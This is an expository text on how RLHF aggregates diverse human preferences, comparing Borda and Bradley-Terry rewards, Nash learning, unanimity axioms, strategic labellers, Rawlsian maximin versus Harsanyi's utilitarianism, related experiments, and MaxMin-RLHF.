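Suppose that the model can give any answer any reward, that every pair comes up equally often and that data are unlimited. Let P(y, z) be the share of choices that favour y over z, and let d = r(y) − r(z). The average loss on this pair is

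−P(y, z) · log σ(d) − (1 − P(y, z)) · log σ(−d).

Its slope in d is σ(d) − P(y, z), the predicted share minus the actual one. Raising r(y) raises d in every pair that contains y, so at the minimum these slopes must add up to zero:

Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ P(y, z), summed over every other answer z.

Dividing the right-hand side by the number of other answers gives the chance that y beats a random alternative. This is the Borda score, and with consistent voters it ranks answers exactly as the Borda count does. Rewards follow the same order. If we add one half to each side for a comparison of y with itself, the left-hand side becomes the same increasing function of r(y) for every answer, so an answer with a higher Borda score always has a higher reward. Halpern and colleagues give this proof and trace the equation back to a 1929 paper on tournament results by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

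### The three policies again

In the three-policy example, suppose first that everyone always picks the policy they prefer. Group A ranks the policies X, Y, Z, group B ranks them Y, Z, X, and group C ranks them Z, X, Y. X gets 120 Borda points from A and 10 from C. The reward model therefore ranks X first, although Y has the largest total utility.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total utility | 430 | 570 | 400 |
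| Borda points per user, no errors | 1.30 | 1.20 | 0.50 |
| Borda points per user, noisy choices | 1.08 | 1.23 | 0.69 |

The fitted rewards are about 1.17 for X, 1.03 for Y and 0 for Z. They reproduce each policy's average win rate but miss the win rate for every pair by 16 percentage points. For instance, they imply that 54 per cent of choices favour X over Y, when 70 per cent do.

In the last row, each user instead picks one policy over another with probability σ(u − v), where u and v are that user's utilities for the two. Y now wins, because members of group A, who prefer X by only 1 unit, pick Y 27 per cent of the time, while members of group B, who prefer Y by 7 units, pick X less than once in a thousand comparisons. People make more errors when they care less, so the error rate gives information about the strength of their preferences that a perfect ranking would not.

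The count reflects the strength of preferences imperfectly. A person's effect on the count is the probability of picking one policy minus the probability of picking the other, which is 0.46 for a member of A and 0.998 for a member of B. The 7-unit preference therefore counts about 2.2 times as much as the 1-unit preference. If choice probabilities rose linearly with the difference in utility, each person's effect would be exactly proportional to that difference, and the Borda ranking would be the utilitarian ranking. The curve σ is nearly straight around zero and flattens further out, so the method is close to utilitarian when preferences are weak relative to the noise. If users in the example were a little more than twice as consistent, X would win again.

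Some developers discard this information on purpose. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects replace the labels for each pair with the majority's choice before fitting a model. The fitted model then ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, which is called the Copeland rule. X would come first, because even with noisy choices it beats Y by 51 to 49 and Z by 57 to 43.

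The result also depends on which answers people compare. If a near-copy of Z is added to the error-free case, and users are split evenly between Z and its copy, X gets 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.9 points per user and Y gets 0.3 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.1. Y overtakes X even though no one has changed their mind. This can easily happen in practice, because language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers that are similar to many others, but the developer must then decide when two answers count as similar.

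Training on the rewards can turn a narrow lead into a large one. The standard objective penalises the language model for moving away from its original behaviour. At the optimum, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times e^(s·r), where r is the answer's reward and a larger s means a weaker penalty. If the three policies start out equally likely, the error-free rewards give X a probability of 46 per cent and Y 40 per cent at s = 1. At s = 10, X has 81 per cent and Y 19 per cent, which leaves almost nothing for Z, the only policy that gives group C more than 1.

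### How much welfare the method can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) work out the largest possible loss for a population whose utilities lie between 0 and 1. Each person picks y over z with probability σ(η · (u(y) − u(z))), where η measures how reliably choices follow utilities. At η = 0 people choose at random, and as η grows they come closer to always picking the answer they prefer, however slight the preference. If people comparing their best possible answer with their worst pick the worst 1% of the time, η is log 99, about 4.6.

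The bounds depend on the quantity

g = (η/2) · (1 + e^(−η))/(1 − e^(−η)),

which is close to η/2 once η is large. If the language model may move as far as it likes from its original behaviour, the distortion of RLHF is at most g², and for large η it is at least about η. With one comparison per person, no method at all can guarantee a distortion below g when there are many possible answers. At η = 4.6 this minimum is about 2.34, while the ceiling for RLHF is about 5.5.

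An example shows why some loss is unavoidable. Let η be 4.6, and suppose that 2.3 per cent of people get a utility of 1 from one special answer and nothing from any other. Everyone else gets nothing from the special answer and 0.01 from each of the others. When people compare the special answer with another, the first group picks it almost every time and the rest pick it slightly less than half the time. These effects cancel, so every pair of answers splits 50 to 50. The special answer has an average utility of about 0.023 and each of the others about 0.0098, a ratio of 2.34, but it can't be told apart from the others using these comparisons. A developer with several comparisons from each person could look for patterns within each person's choices, though Gölz and colleagues prove that common voting rules, including Borda, still can't do better than this bound.

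In practice, the model has to stay close to its original behaviour, and the bound of g² then no longer holds. Suppose η is 10 and nearly all comparisons involve an answer c that the original model hardly ever gives. Almost everyone gets 1 from c, 0.1 from a and nothing from b. Two people in every 10,000 get 1 from b and nothing from the others. Both a and b nearly always lose to c, but b loses slightly less often because the few people who value it pick it reliably. The fit therefore gives b a higher reward than a. The model can't move far enough to give c, so training pushes it towards b, whose average utility is about 500 times lower than a's.

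Gölz and colleagues prove that such losses can grow exponentially with η, and without limit if the developer chooses the pairs in a correlated way. They leave open whether RLHF does better when people compare answers drawn from the original model, a setup that would rule out this example. Their results also apply to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to users' votes. The top-ranked model there could be far less useful to the average user than a lower-ranked one.

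### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

Nash learning from human feedback trains a policy without a reward model. The goal is a policy whose answers win at least half of all comparisons, on average, against those of any rival policy. Such a policy is an equilibrium of a game between two policies, each scored by how often people prefer its answers to the other's. With a fixed list of answers and no penalty for moving away from the original model, the equilibrium is a maximal lottery, the result of a voting method from the 1960s and 1980s that returns probabilities instead of a single winner.

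The 23 ballots from the first section show how maximal lotteries differ from Borda. P beats Q by 1 vote, Q beats R by 3 and R beats P by 7. The maximal lottery gives each option a probability proportional to the margin between the other two, so P gets 3/11, Q gets 7/11 and R gets 1/11. Against P, the lottery loses by 1 vote with probability 7/11 and wins by 7 with probability 1/11, so its expected margin is zero. The same is true against Q and R. Borda, and therefore RLHF, would rank R first.

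Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning has a distortion of exactly g, the best possible guarantee, whatever the original model and however far the new one may move from it. The proof replaces the curve σ with straight lines. For utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

σ(η(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ η · (u/4 − ℓv), where ℓ = (σ(η) − 1/2)/η.

Here 1/4 is the slope of σ at zero, and ℓ is its average slope between 0 and η. Let u come from the learned policy and v from the policy with the highest average utility. The learned policy wins at least half the time, so the average of the left-hand side is at least zero. The average of u/4 is then at least the average of ℓv, and the welfare ratio is at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals g. The proof for Borda needs this kind of step twice, so its bound is g squared.

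A method with a better guarantee can still give a worse result in a particular case. In the three-policy example, X beats both alternatives head to head, with or without noise, so Nash learning selects X and gets 430 of a possible 570. RLHF selects Y when choices are noisy and gets all 570. Group C does slightly better under Nash learning here, because its members get 1 under X and nothing under Y. This is accidental, since Nash learning compares average win rates across the whole population and sets no minimum for anyone.

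Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the guarantee to each group separately. Their algorithm gives users different answers depending on which groups they belong to, and the groups may overlap. Given enough comparisons, its distortion is at most g for every group on a list fixed in advance, measured against the best single policy for that group. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. The worst-off group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning.

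If an assistant could recognise the three groups in the running example, it could give each one its favourite policy, for a total of 670. This avoids the conflict between the groups without resolving it, and it cannot work where the same behaviour must apply to everyone, such as a rule about which dangerous requests to refuse. It also helps a minority only if the developer has listed that minority and the system can recognise its members. Smaller groups need a larger overall sample to get the same accuracy.

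### When everyone agrees and the model doesn't

The Borda result assumed that the model could give each answer its own reward. A real reward model has to score answers that nobody has compared, so it computes rewards from features that answers share. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest version, in which the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features and fitting only chooses the weights. It shows that a model fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss, or any of a wide class of similar losses, can violate unanimity by giving one answer a lower reward than another even though everyone prefers the first.

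Their counterexample starts with three answers, each scored on two features, at (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Suppose 60 per cent of people want the sum of the two features to be high, and the other 40 per cent want the first feature to be low. The two groups disagree about every pair, so each pair splits 60 to 40. By symmetry, the best fit spaces the three rewards evenly, which requires a positive weight on the first feature and a weight of zero on the second.

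Suppose each answer also has a near-copy, with the copy of (0, 0) at (−0.01, 0.02). The first camp prefers this copy to the original because the sum of its features is higher, and the second camp prefers it because its first feature is lower. The weights hardly change, because the comparisons between distant answers still dominate the loss. The model therefore gives the copy a lower reward than the original, even though everyone prefers the copy.

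Ge and colleagues also show that no linear method that uses only the majority's choice on each pair can always respect unanimity. Their own rule always does. It fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers only the answers that some set of weights could place there without contradicting a unanimous preference, and picks the one with the most majority wins. The rule also matches the majority's choice on every pair whenever a single set of weights can do so.

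Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that unanimity can still fail with more flexible models, where the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree or the output of a small neural network of fixed width with bounded weights. For linear rewards, they restore unanimity by changing the data. If the differences between compared answers point in all directions equally often and all have the same length, the fitted model respects every unanimous preference, including those about answers outside the training data. It can still contradict majorities. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is a defect, because a rule that always follows the majority would have to switch completely from one camp's values to the other's as the split passed 50 per cent.

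Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, take the comparisons as given and let each answer's reward differ from the model's weighted sum by some slack. They compute the smallest total slack that satisfies unanimity and agrees with majorities wherever these don't form a cycle. The slack is specific to those answers and can't be used to score new ones, so a second version of the method chooses weights that produce few violations without slack. On a real dataset with labels from individual people, these weights violated unanimous or majority preferences 16 per cent less often than a standard linear Bradley-Terry fit did.

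These failures matter less for welfare than they may seem to. In the counterexample, the unanimous preference is between two nearly identical answers, so ranking them wrongly hardly lowers anyone's welfare, and none of the theorems bounds the size of the loss. Large groups of labellers are also rarely unanimous. Hollender and Kraiczy think unanimity is more relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, since a reward model could then give a higher score to an answer that is worse on every principle.

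### Labellers who want to steer the result

All of these results assume that people report honestly, which the standard method gives them little reason to do. When choices in the three-policy example are noisy, Y wins and members of group A get 5. Suppose 23 of the group's 60 members instead pick X every time it comes up. X then overtakes Y, everyone in group A gets 6, and the total falls from 570 to 430. The 23 are still picking the policy they prefer, but doing so every time makes a weak preference look strong, and the developer can't tell them from people who feel strongly. If the members who do this also always pick Z over Y, eleven of them are enough for X to overtake Y.

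*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines methods that estimate a separate reward function for each labeller and then combine them. In one example, answer A has features (½, ½) and answer B has features (¾, 0). The first labeller cares only about the first feature and the second labeller only about the second. A method that maximises the sum of rewards selects A, which gives each labeller ½. If the first labeller pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, A's reported total drops from 1 to ½ and the method selects B, whose total is ¾. This raises the first labeller's true reward to ¾ and reduces the second's to 0.

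A single labeller can do much more damage than this. Suppose one answer has a lot of a feature that nobody cares about and a little of one that the labeller likes. By claiming to care enormously about the first feature, the labeller can make that answer win, even if the group loses almost all of its welfare and the labeller gains very little.

Preventing all such lies can greatly reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method with k labellers secures at most 1/k of the best possible welfare. Their proof uses an extension of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem to lotteries, under which a strategyproof rule must be a random mixture of dictatorships and rules that only ever choose between two fixed options. Suppose each labeller has a different favourite, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else, and they all share a second choice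 worth nearly 1 to everybody. Choosing that second option would give a total welfare of nearly k. A dictator never picks it, and if there are enough other options, the two-option rules hardly ever do either, so the total is only about 1. The loss can be much smaller in ordinary cases. In the three-policy example, random dictatorship still secures 82 per cent of the maximum.

As a remedy, Kleine Buening and colleagues propose replacing the average with a median. The developer estimates how much weight each labeller puts on each feature, takes the median weight for every feature, and trains a policy on those medians with a cautious allowance for estimation error. Suppose three labellers put weights of 1, 2 and 6 on a feature. If the third reports 100 instead of 6, the median stays at 2, but the average rises from 3 to about 34. Labellers still have a small incentive to lie because the weights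 are only estimates, but this incentive shrinks as each labeller provides more comparisons.

The guarantee requires that a policy can raise or lower each feature independently of the others. Real features of an answer, such as length and level of detail, often change together, and a labeller could then gain by giving up influence over one feature to get more of another. The developer also needs to know who made each comparison and to collect enough comparisons from each labeller, whereas the standard method can pool single comparisons from anonymous labellers.

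The median also approaches the utilitarian result only if the median weight is close to the average weight. This holds when tastes are spread symmetrically, but the two can be far apart when a minority feels strongly. If 60 people put a weight of 1 on a feature and 40 put a weight of −9 on it, the average is −3 and the median is 1. The policy then supplies as much of the feature as it can, and adding more comparisons or more labellers in the same proportions won't change that.

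## The worst-off first: Rawls's rule and experiments on what people choose

A large enough majority can outweigh any minority under a weighted sum, and a median can ignore a minority however strongly its members feel. Maximin gives the worst-off a claim that no number of other people can outweigh. John Rawls made the best-known case for such a rule in *A Theory of Justice*, but he made it for a society's basic institutions, not for every choice that affects many people.

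### Rawls's argument

Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own class, talents or interests. Each wants to do as well as possible for themselves and their descendants, but nobody can tailor the principles to their own advantage. Harsanyi's impartial observer is in much the same position, except that the observer gives every identity the same probability. Harsanyi (1975) reports in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* that Rawls accepted equal probabilities as the reasonable choice if people behind the veil used probabilities at all. Rawls objected that they have no evidence for assigning any.

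Rawls thought these people would agree on two principles. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties and takes priority over economic gains. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if everyone has a fair chance at the better positions and the inequalities benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. Rawls called this last requirement the difference principle. It lets surgeons earn more than cleaners, for example, if the higher pay improves the prospects of the poorest.

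The difference principle applies maximin to institutions. Rawls didn't recommend maximin for decisions in general, but thought it reasonable when three conditions hold. *Justice, What Money Can Buy* (Teng, Wang and Yang) draws these conditions from his text: people don't know how likely they are to end up in each position; they care little about gains above the minimum they can guarantee themselves, compared with what they might lose; and the alternatives include outcomes they could hardly accept.

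Whether these conditions hold depends on what the utilities stand for. Suppose the policies in the three-policy example govern how the assistant handles medical emergencies, and a utility of 0 means that group C gets no usable advice. Refusing to gamble on Y then seems sensible. If the policies differ only in how chatty the assistant is, a 0 is a minor annoyance and there is little reason to give up group B's 9 to avoid it, but maximin still selects Z.

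Rawls also measured people's positions by primary goods instead of utilities. Primary goods, such as rights, opportunities, income and wealth, are useful whatever a person wants from life. By this measure, someone with expensive tastes isn't among the worst-off just because they are hard to satisfy. The numbers in the three-policy table are utilities, so Rawls's argument doesn't apply to them directly.

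Philosophers disagree about which institutions the two principles cover. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* describes one reading that includes only institutions with legal powers of coercion, and another that includes those that profoundly affect people's lives. An algorithm that advises judges on bail is part of a coercive institution, while a company's chatbot could be covered only under the second reading.

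### Leximin and Hammond's equity axiom

Maximin gives no weight to gains for anyone who isn't worst off. If the operator improved Z so that members of group B got 9 instead of 4, while everyone else still got 4, maximin would rank the two versions equally.

Leximin removes this defect. It compares the worst-off person in each outcome, then the second worst-off, and so on until two differ. Between the two versions of Z, the first 70 comparisons tie at 4 and the 71st is 4 against 9, so leximin ranks the improved version higher. Rawls favoured this form of the difference principle where a more specific rule was needed.

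The economist Peter Hammond showed how leximin follows from a condition on conflicts between two people. Suppose only persons i and j have different utilities in outcomes x and y, and i is worse off than j in both. Hammond's equity axiom is that society should then side with i. In symbols, if

uᵢ(y) < uᵢ(x) < uⱼ(x) < uⱼ(y)

and everyone else is indifferent, then x is better than y. The axiom requires comparisons of levels, to identify who is worse off, but it makes no use of how much i gains or j loses.

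Applying the axiom repeatedly gives the worst-off person absolute priority. Suppose one person has a utility of 1 and a thousand others have 100 each. Raising the first person to 1.0001 while lowering one of the others to 3 affects only two people, and the one who gains is worse off both before and after, so the change is an improvement under the axiom. Raising the first person to 1.0002 while lowering another from 100 to 3 is also an improvement. After a thousand such steps, the first person has 1.1 and everyone else has 3. If each step is an improvement and the ranking has no cycles, the last outcome must be better than the first, even though one person has gained a tenth of a unit and a thousand people have lost 97 units each.

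Hammond proved in 1976 that leximin is the only ranking that satisfies the equity axiom, treats everyone alike, and counts a gain to one person as an improvement when nobody else is affected. Hammond (1979), in *Equity in Two Person Situations*, extended the idea to other standards of equity. If a society applies such a standard whenever only two people's interests conflict, it must apply the same standard to choices that affect everybody. The result assumes that people's welfare can take any values and that the ranking of two options depends only on people's welfare in those two options. Sen derives leximin in a closely related way in *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics*.

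Anyone who accepts Hammond's axiom has already agreed that a gain of 0.0001 to one person can justify a loss of 97 to another, even though the axiom looks modest because it concerns only two people at a time. A weaker condition, under which the worse-off person takes priority only when their gain is at least half the other's loss, would block every step in the example. But it would require comparing one person's gain with another's loss, which Hammond's axiom avoids.

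### Harsanyi's objections

Harsanyi attacked maximin first as a rule for individual choice. Someone in New York can keep a tedious, badly paid job there or fly to Chicago for an excellent one. The worst result of flying is death in a crash, so maximin recommends the bad job however safe the flight. By the same reasoning, it would rule out ever crossing a street. If dying would be a thousand times as great a loss as the better job is a gain, expected utility favors flying when the chance of a crash is below about one in a thousand, as it is on any airline.

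Harsanyi argued that refusing to name probabilities doesn't avoid this problem, because people's choices imply probabilities anyway. Someone might be offered a choice between two bets, one that pays $100 if a candidate wins and one that pays $100 if the candidate loses. If they pick the first, they are acting as though the candidate's chance of winning is at least a half. By the same reasoning, people who use maximin behind the veil are acting as though they were almost certain to become the worst-off member of society, and Harsanyi saw no justification for that belief.

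Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagree because they hold different moral ideals, not because either made an error in decision theory. On this reading, Rawls left out probabilities to model autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality between separate people. Harsanyi's equal probabilities express an impersonal ideal in which everyone's utility is averaged. This seems right about Rawls's aims, but it also means the veil can't independently support maximin, because Rawls's description of the veil already contains his ideal.

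Harsanyi's moral examples don't depend on probabilities. In one, a doctor has enough antibiotic to treat only one of two patients with pneumonia. One patient is otherwise healthy and would recover fully with the drug, while the other has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer. The difference principle requires treating the cancer patient, who is worse off. In another, society can fund either advanced mathematics for a gifted student who longs to study it, or training that would slightly help a person with a severe intellectual disability. The difference principle requires funding the training, even if many students must lose their education to pay for it.

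The three-policy example is less extreme. Choosing Z over Y gives group C 40 more units in total but takes 210 from the other two groups. The total under maximin is therefore 170 units below the possible 570, a loss of about 30 per cent. In the case of the thousand people, the best achievable total is about 33 times the total under maximin. Raising the thousand people's starting utility can make this ratio arbitrarily large, so maximin's distortion has no upper limit.

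### Replies, and the case for a floor

Rawls answered in 1974 that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", meant for institutions, not for a doctor's choice between patients. Harsanyi replied that the examples work at any scale. A country must decide whether its health service should give priority to the patients who can benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill, a choice that affects hundreds of thousands of people. Anyone who applies different principles above a certain number of people has to say what that number is and why.

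Harsanyi's reply works against a distinction based on size alone. It is weaker against Rawls's other restrictions, because the antibiotic example compares patients by their health and prospects, whereas the difference principle compares shares of primary goods such as income and opportunity. Applied between generations, the difference principle would rule out any net saving for the future, because technical progress should make later generations richer anyway. Rawls avoided this result by giving the people behind the veil some concern for their descendants, which Harsanyi called ad hoc. The usual utilitarian calculation can instead require too much saving, sometimes more than half of a country's income.

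Rawls also appealed to Kant's principle that people should treat one another as ends and never only as means. On this view, a society that denies the worst-off something because others would benefit more from it is using the worst-off for other people's good. Harsanyi objected that denying someone a resource they never owned isn't using them. He added that if it were, refusing to meet one person's urgent need in order to meet another's trivial one would be a clearer case of the same wrong.

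Leximin doesn't answer these objections, because it departs from maximin only when there is a tie. A welfare floor answers them better. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, quote the philosopher Richard Hare, who thought that Rawls's arguments supported insurance against disaster and not maximin. People insure their houses because losing everything in a fire would be a calamity, but they don't put more protection ahead of every other use of their money. Rawls came to accept a welfare floor as a reasonable alternative, though not the best one. A 1995 introduction to *Political Liberalism* includes, among the reasonable conceptions of justice, one that promotes general welfare as long as everyone has a sufficient minimum.

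A floor limits the problem but doesn't remove it. In the case of the thousand people, a floor of 1 allows the original outcome, with its total of 100,001. A floor of 1.05 rules it out, and the thousand must again lose 97 units each to give one person another tenth of a unit. Designers who use a floor need a reason for setting it at a particular level, such as the point below which people can't meet basic needs. They also need a plan for cases where reaching it would mean ruinous losses for others.

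### Claiming to be badly off

Maximin gives people a reason to exaggerate how badly off they are. Suppose a member of group A subtracts 10 from each of their utilities and reports −4 for X, −5 for Y and −6 for Z. This person now appears worst off under every policy, so their report alone determines every minimum and X wins. Anyone who can make such a claim believable decides the outcome. Others can respond by claiming to be even worse off, and the reports soon contain no information about who needs help. The same claim wouldn't affect the choice under a weighted sum, because it would lower all three totals by the same amount.

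A cap on reports doesn't solve the problem, because a false 0 for Z is enough to make X win. Checking the reports is more promising. Primary goods help here, because a tax office can verify someone's income more easily than their satisfaction, but people can still hide income or earn less than they could.

Maximin does prevent a group from changing the result by adding people with the same utilities, because duplicates leave the lowest utility for each option unchanged. Splitting group C in two has no effect for the same reason. Under an unweighted sum, group C could get Z chosen by registering 43 extra accounts with its own utilities, which would raise Z's total to 572 against 570 for Y. An extra account affects maximin only if its owner reports a utility lower than anyone else's. This protection weakens when a developer compares group averages, as in training a model for its least satisfied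 group, because dividing a group can then reveal a badly off subgroup that the average had hidden.

### What groups chose for incomes

The political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer tested Rawls's prediction about what people would choose behind the veil. *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey, 1987) reported the first results, and the 1992 book combined them with later experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland.

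Students in groups of five read about four principles: maximise the lowest income, maximise the average income, maximise the average while keeping every income at or above a floor, or maximise the average while limiting the gap between richest and poorest. Groups that chose a floor or a limit also had to set its amount. The booklet illustrated the principles with four income distributions, shown here in thousands of dollars a year. The averages in the last row are calculated as if the five income classes were equal in size.

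| Income class | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 32 | 28 | 31 | 21 |
| Medium high | 27 | 22 | 24 | 20 |
| Medium | 24 | 20 | 21 | 19 |
| Medium low | 13 | 17 | 16 | 16 |
| Low | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
| Average | 21.6 | 20.0 | 21.2 | 18.2 |

Maximising the lowest income selects distribution 4, and maximising the average selects distribution 1. A floor of $13,000 selects distribution 3.

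The students had to pass a test on the principles. In the basic version, they then made four practice choices, drew an income class from a bag after each one, and received $1 for every $10,000 of income. Next, the group discussed the principles for as long as it liked and tried to choose one unanimously by secret ballot. The chosen principle determined which distributions could apply, and chance determined the distribution and each member's place in it. If the group failed to agree, the experimenters picked a distribution at random from the full set.

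Only one of the 81 groups that made a choice decided to maximise the lowest income. Ten chose to maximise the average income, and 78 per cent chose an income floor. Every North American group that needed unanimity reached it. The seven groups that failed to agree were all in Poland, where the experimenters stopped the discussion after five minutes. Members who argued for a floor said that nobody should starve but that people should also have a reason to work. The average floor was between $10,000 and $11,500 at the three North American sites, and almost $20,000 in Poland. The North American floors were a little above the poverty line the researchers used.

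The stakes were far smaller than the lifetime prospects Rawls had in mind. At the practice rate, the choice between distributions 1 and 4 would change the poorest person's pay by 30 cents. The researchers tried to make bad results more vivid by lowering the poorest incomes in some practice rounds and giving some students a $40 credit from which they could only lose. Maximin still had almost no support. Attitudes to risk don't seem to explain this. The only link in the 1987 data was a weak tendency for people more willing to take risks to be slightly more favourable to maximin.

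The booklet may have made maximin look worse than it is, because students read in it that nobody's income could rise under this principle unless the lowest incomes rose too. Maximin is indifferent to gains that leave the lowest incomes unchanged, and leximin ranks them as improvements. An income floor was also an easy compromise for a group that needed unanimity, since members could adjust its level until everyone agreed.

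The results also do not count strongly against Harsanyi, whose theory maximises average utility, not average income. If an extra dollar is worth less to a richer person, a utilitarian also has a reason to protect low incomes. For instance, if utility is the logarithm of income and the classes are equal in size, distribution 3 has the highest average utility, so a utilitarian would choose the same distribution as a group that set a floor of $13,000.

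### When losing costs more

Later experiments found that support for maximin depends on how the researchers set up the choice. Michelbach, Scott and colleagues (2003), in *Doing Rawls Justice*, asked people to rate nine income distributions for an imaginary country where they would not live. Most people weighed several principles at once, including equality, need and average income, but a considerable minority ranked the distributions as maximin would. Teng and colleagues put this minority at 20 per cent. They also cite two experiments behind a veil of ignorance, published in 2005 and 2010, in which only 9 and 13.7 per cent of people followed the difference principle.

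Teng and colleagues suspected that these experiments had left out primary goods, because a small payment doesn't affect what a person can do afterwards. In their experiment, participants chose how to divide tokens between two players without knowing which player they would be. The options ranged from 240 and 0 to 80 and 80, and each step towards equality took 20 tokens from one player and gave only 10 to the other. Both players then earned 30 tokens for each slider they moved to the exact middle of a line on a screen. In one version, players who had received fewer than 75 tokens had to do this without a numerical scale, which made it much harder.

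A clear majority chose 80 and 80 in that version, and more than a third still did so when the researchers made losing the scale less harmful. This supports Rawls's view that people will guarantee the minimum when falling below it would damage their later prospects, but it fits Harsanyi's view equally well. The equal split lowers a player's expected tokens by 40, from 120 to 80, but removes a 50 per cent risk of working without the scale. For someone who would complete at least three more sliders with the scale, avoiding that risk is worth at least 45 tokens, so the equal split also has the higher expected payoff. Harsanyi had said that maximin is reasonable only where it roughly agrees with expected utility, as it did in this experiment.

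### Choosing a rule for an AI assistant

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) applied the veil to an AI system in five online studies, reported in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*. They recruited 2,508 people and kept the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. Each participant harvested trees in a group with three bots, which most participants believed were people. Each group member had a field, and the four fields ranged from sparse to dense. Participants earned a bonus for each tree in their own field, including any that an AI assistant added.

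Each participant chose one of two principles for the assistant to follow. Under the maximising principle, it would collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping players in the dense fields. Under the prioritarian principle, it would collect trees for the most disadvantaged players. Participants in the veil condition chose before learning which field they had, while those in the control condition already knew.

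In the first study, the odds of choosing the prioritarian principle were 9.3 times as high behind the veil, though the estimate was imprecise (95 per cent confidence interval 2.7 to 37.6). In two larger studies, the ratios were 2.6 and 2.2. In one of these, participants steered a figure around a virtual field for a minute instead of reading about the harvest. In a fourth study, participants knew that the other players were bots, and the ratio was 4.5, though the result was barely statistically significant. The effect disappeared in the fifth study, which used the same bar charts but called the options "Principle A" and "Principle B". People's choices therefore seem to depend on how a principle is worded as well as on its consequences.

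The researchers also tested whether people would keep the principle they had chosen. After the harvest, each participant learned of a new, randomly assigned field and said which principle they would choose for another round. Some now had a selfish reason to switch. In the second study, 66 per cent of those who had chosen the prioritarian principle behind the veil kept it despite a selfish reason to switch, compared with 30 per cent in the control condition. Among people who had chosen the maximising principle and now had a selfish reason to switch, only about 30 per cent kept it in either condition. The second round was hypothetical, so nobody lost money by keeping their principle.

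Weidinger and colleagues conclude that fairness mattered more than caution. By one statistical measure, whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil in the first study, while attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5 per cent. The first figure probably overstates the influence of fairness, because participants explained their choices after making them, and someone who has just told an assistant to help the disadvantaged is likely to mention fairness whatever their original reason. The effect also persisted when participants knew there was nobody else to be fair to.

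Most of Weidinger and colleagues' participants behind the veil chose to help the worst-off, whereas almost none of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups chose maximin. The options offered can explain much of this difference. Weidinger and colleagues didn't offer a principle with a guaranteed minimum, so participants who wanted to protect the worst-off without giving them absolute priority had to choose the prioritarian principle. The results are good evidence that people who don't know their own position want an assistant to protect disadvantaged users. They don't show that people would accept a loss of any size to others for a small gain to the worst-off, and Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing principles that combine a guaranteed minimum with maximisation.

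## MaxMin-RLHF: a language model trained for its least satisfied group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) was one of the first attempts to build an explicit maximin rule into RLHF and to work out from people's choices which groups exist and how well the model serves each. A language model's developer has to infer this, whereas anyone could see which player was worst off in the simple game where Weidinger and colleagues' assistant harvested trees.

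### What a single reward model gets wrong

Suppose a minority supplies 20 per cent of the comparisons and picks answer y over answer z 90 per cent of the time, while the majority picks y only 20 per cent of the time. In the pooled data, y wins 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 34 per cent of the time. A reward model that reproduces this figure underestimates how often the minority picks y by 56 percentage points and overestimates how often the majority does by 14. The groups differ by 70 points, and each group's error is that difference times the other group's share of the comparisons.

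Chakraborty and colleagues extend this arithmetic to reward models that compute a weighted sum of an answer's features. They measure the disagreement between two groups by total variation distance, which for a single pair of answers is the gap between the groups' choice probabilities. If η is a group's share of the data, the weights that fit the pooled comparisons must differ from the weights that fit that group by at least

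ε · (1 − η) / (4D),

where D is an upper limit on the length of the feature vectors. With two groups, ε is the distance between them. With more, it is the group's distance from some other group j, minus the largest distance between j and any of the rest. The bound applies only when this is positive, meaning that the group is an outlier.

A second theorem sets a minimum for each group's alignment gap, which is the score the group would give a language model trained for it alone minus the score it gives the shared language model. This minimum rises with the square of ε(1 − η), although the published formula omits the square that its proof implies. With two groups split 80 to 20, the minimum is 16 times as high for the minority as for the majority.

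Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result, but that overstates what they prove. The proof assumes that one reward model can match the pooled choice shares, which was not true in the three-policy example. Some gap is also unavoidable for any shared model, including one trained by maximin, because no single model can be ideal for two groups that want different things. The theorem is more useful as a warning that, under pooled training, the gap is likely to fall on small groups with unusual preferences.

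### Finding the groups and training for the lowest

The method first sorts people into groups with expectation-maximisation, a standard technique for data from several unlabelled sources. It then trains the language model.

1. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each.
2. For each person, the algorithm multiplies the probabilities that a reward model gives to that person's recorded choices. It assigns the person to the reward model with the highest product.
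3. It refits each reward model to the choices of the people assigned to it, and repeats steps 2 and 3 until the groups settle.
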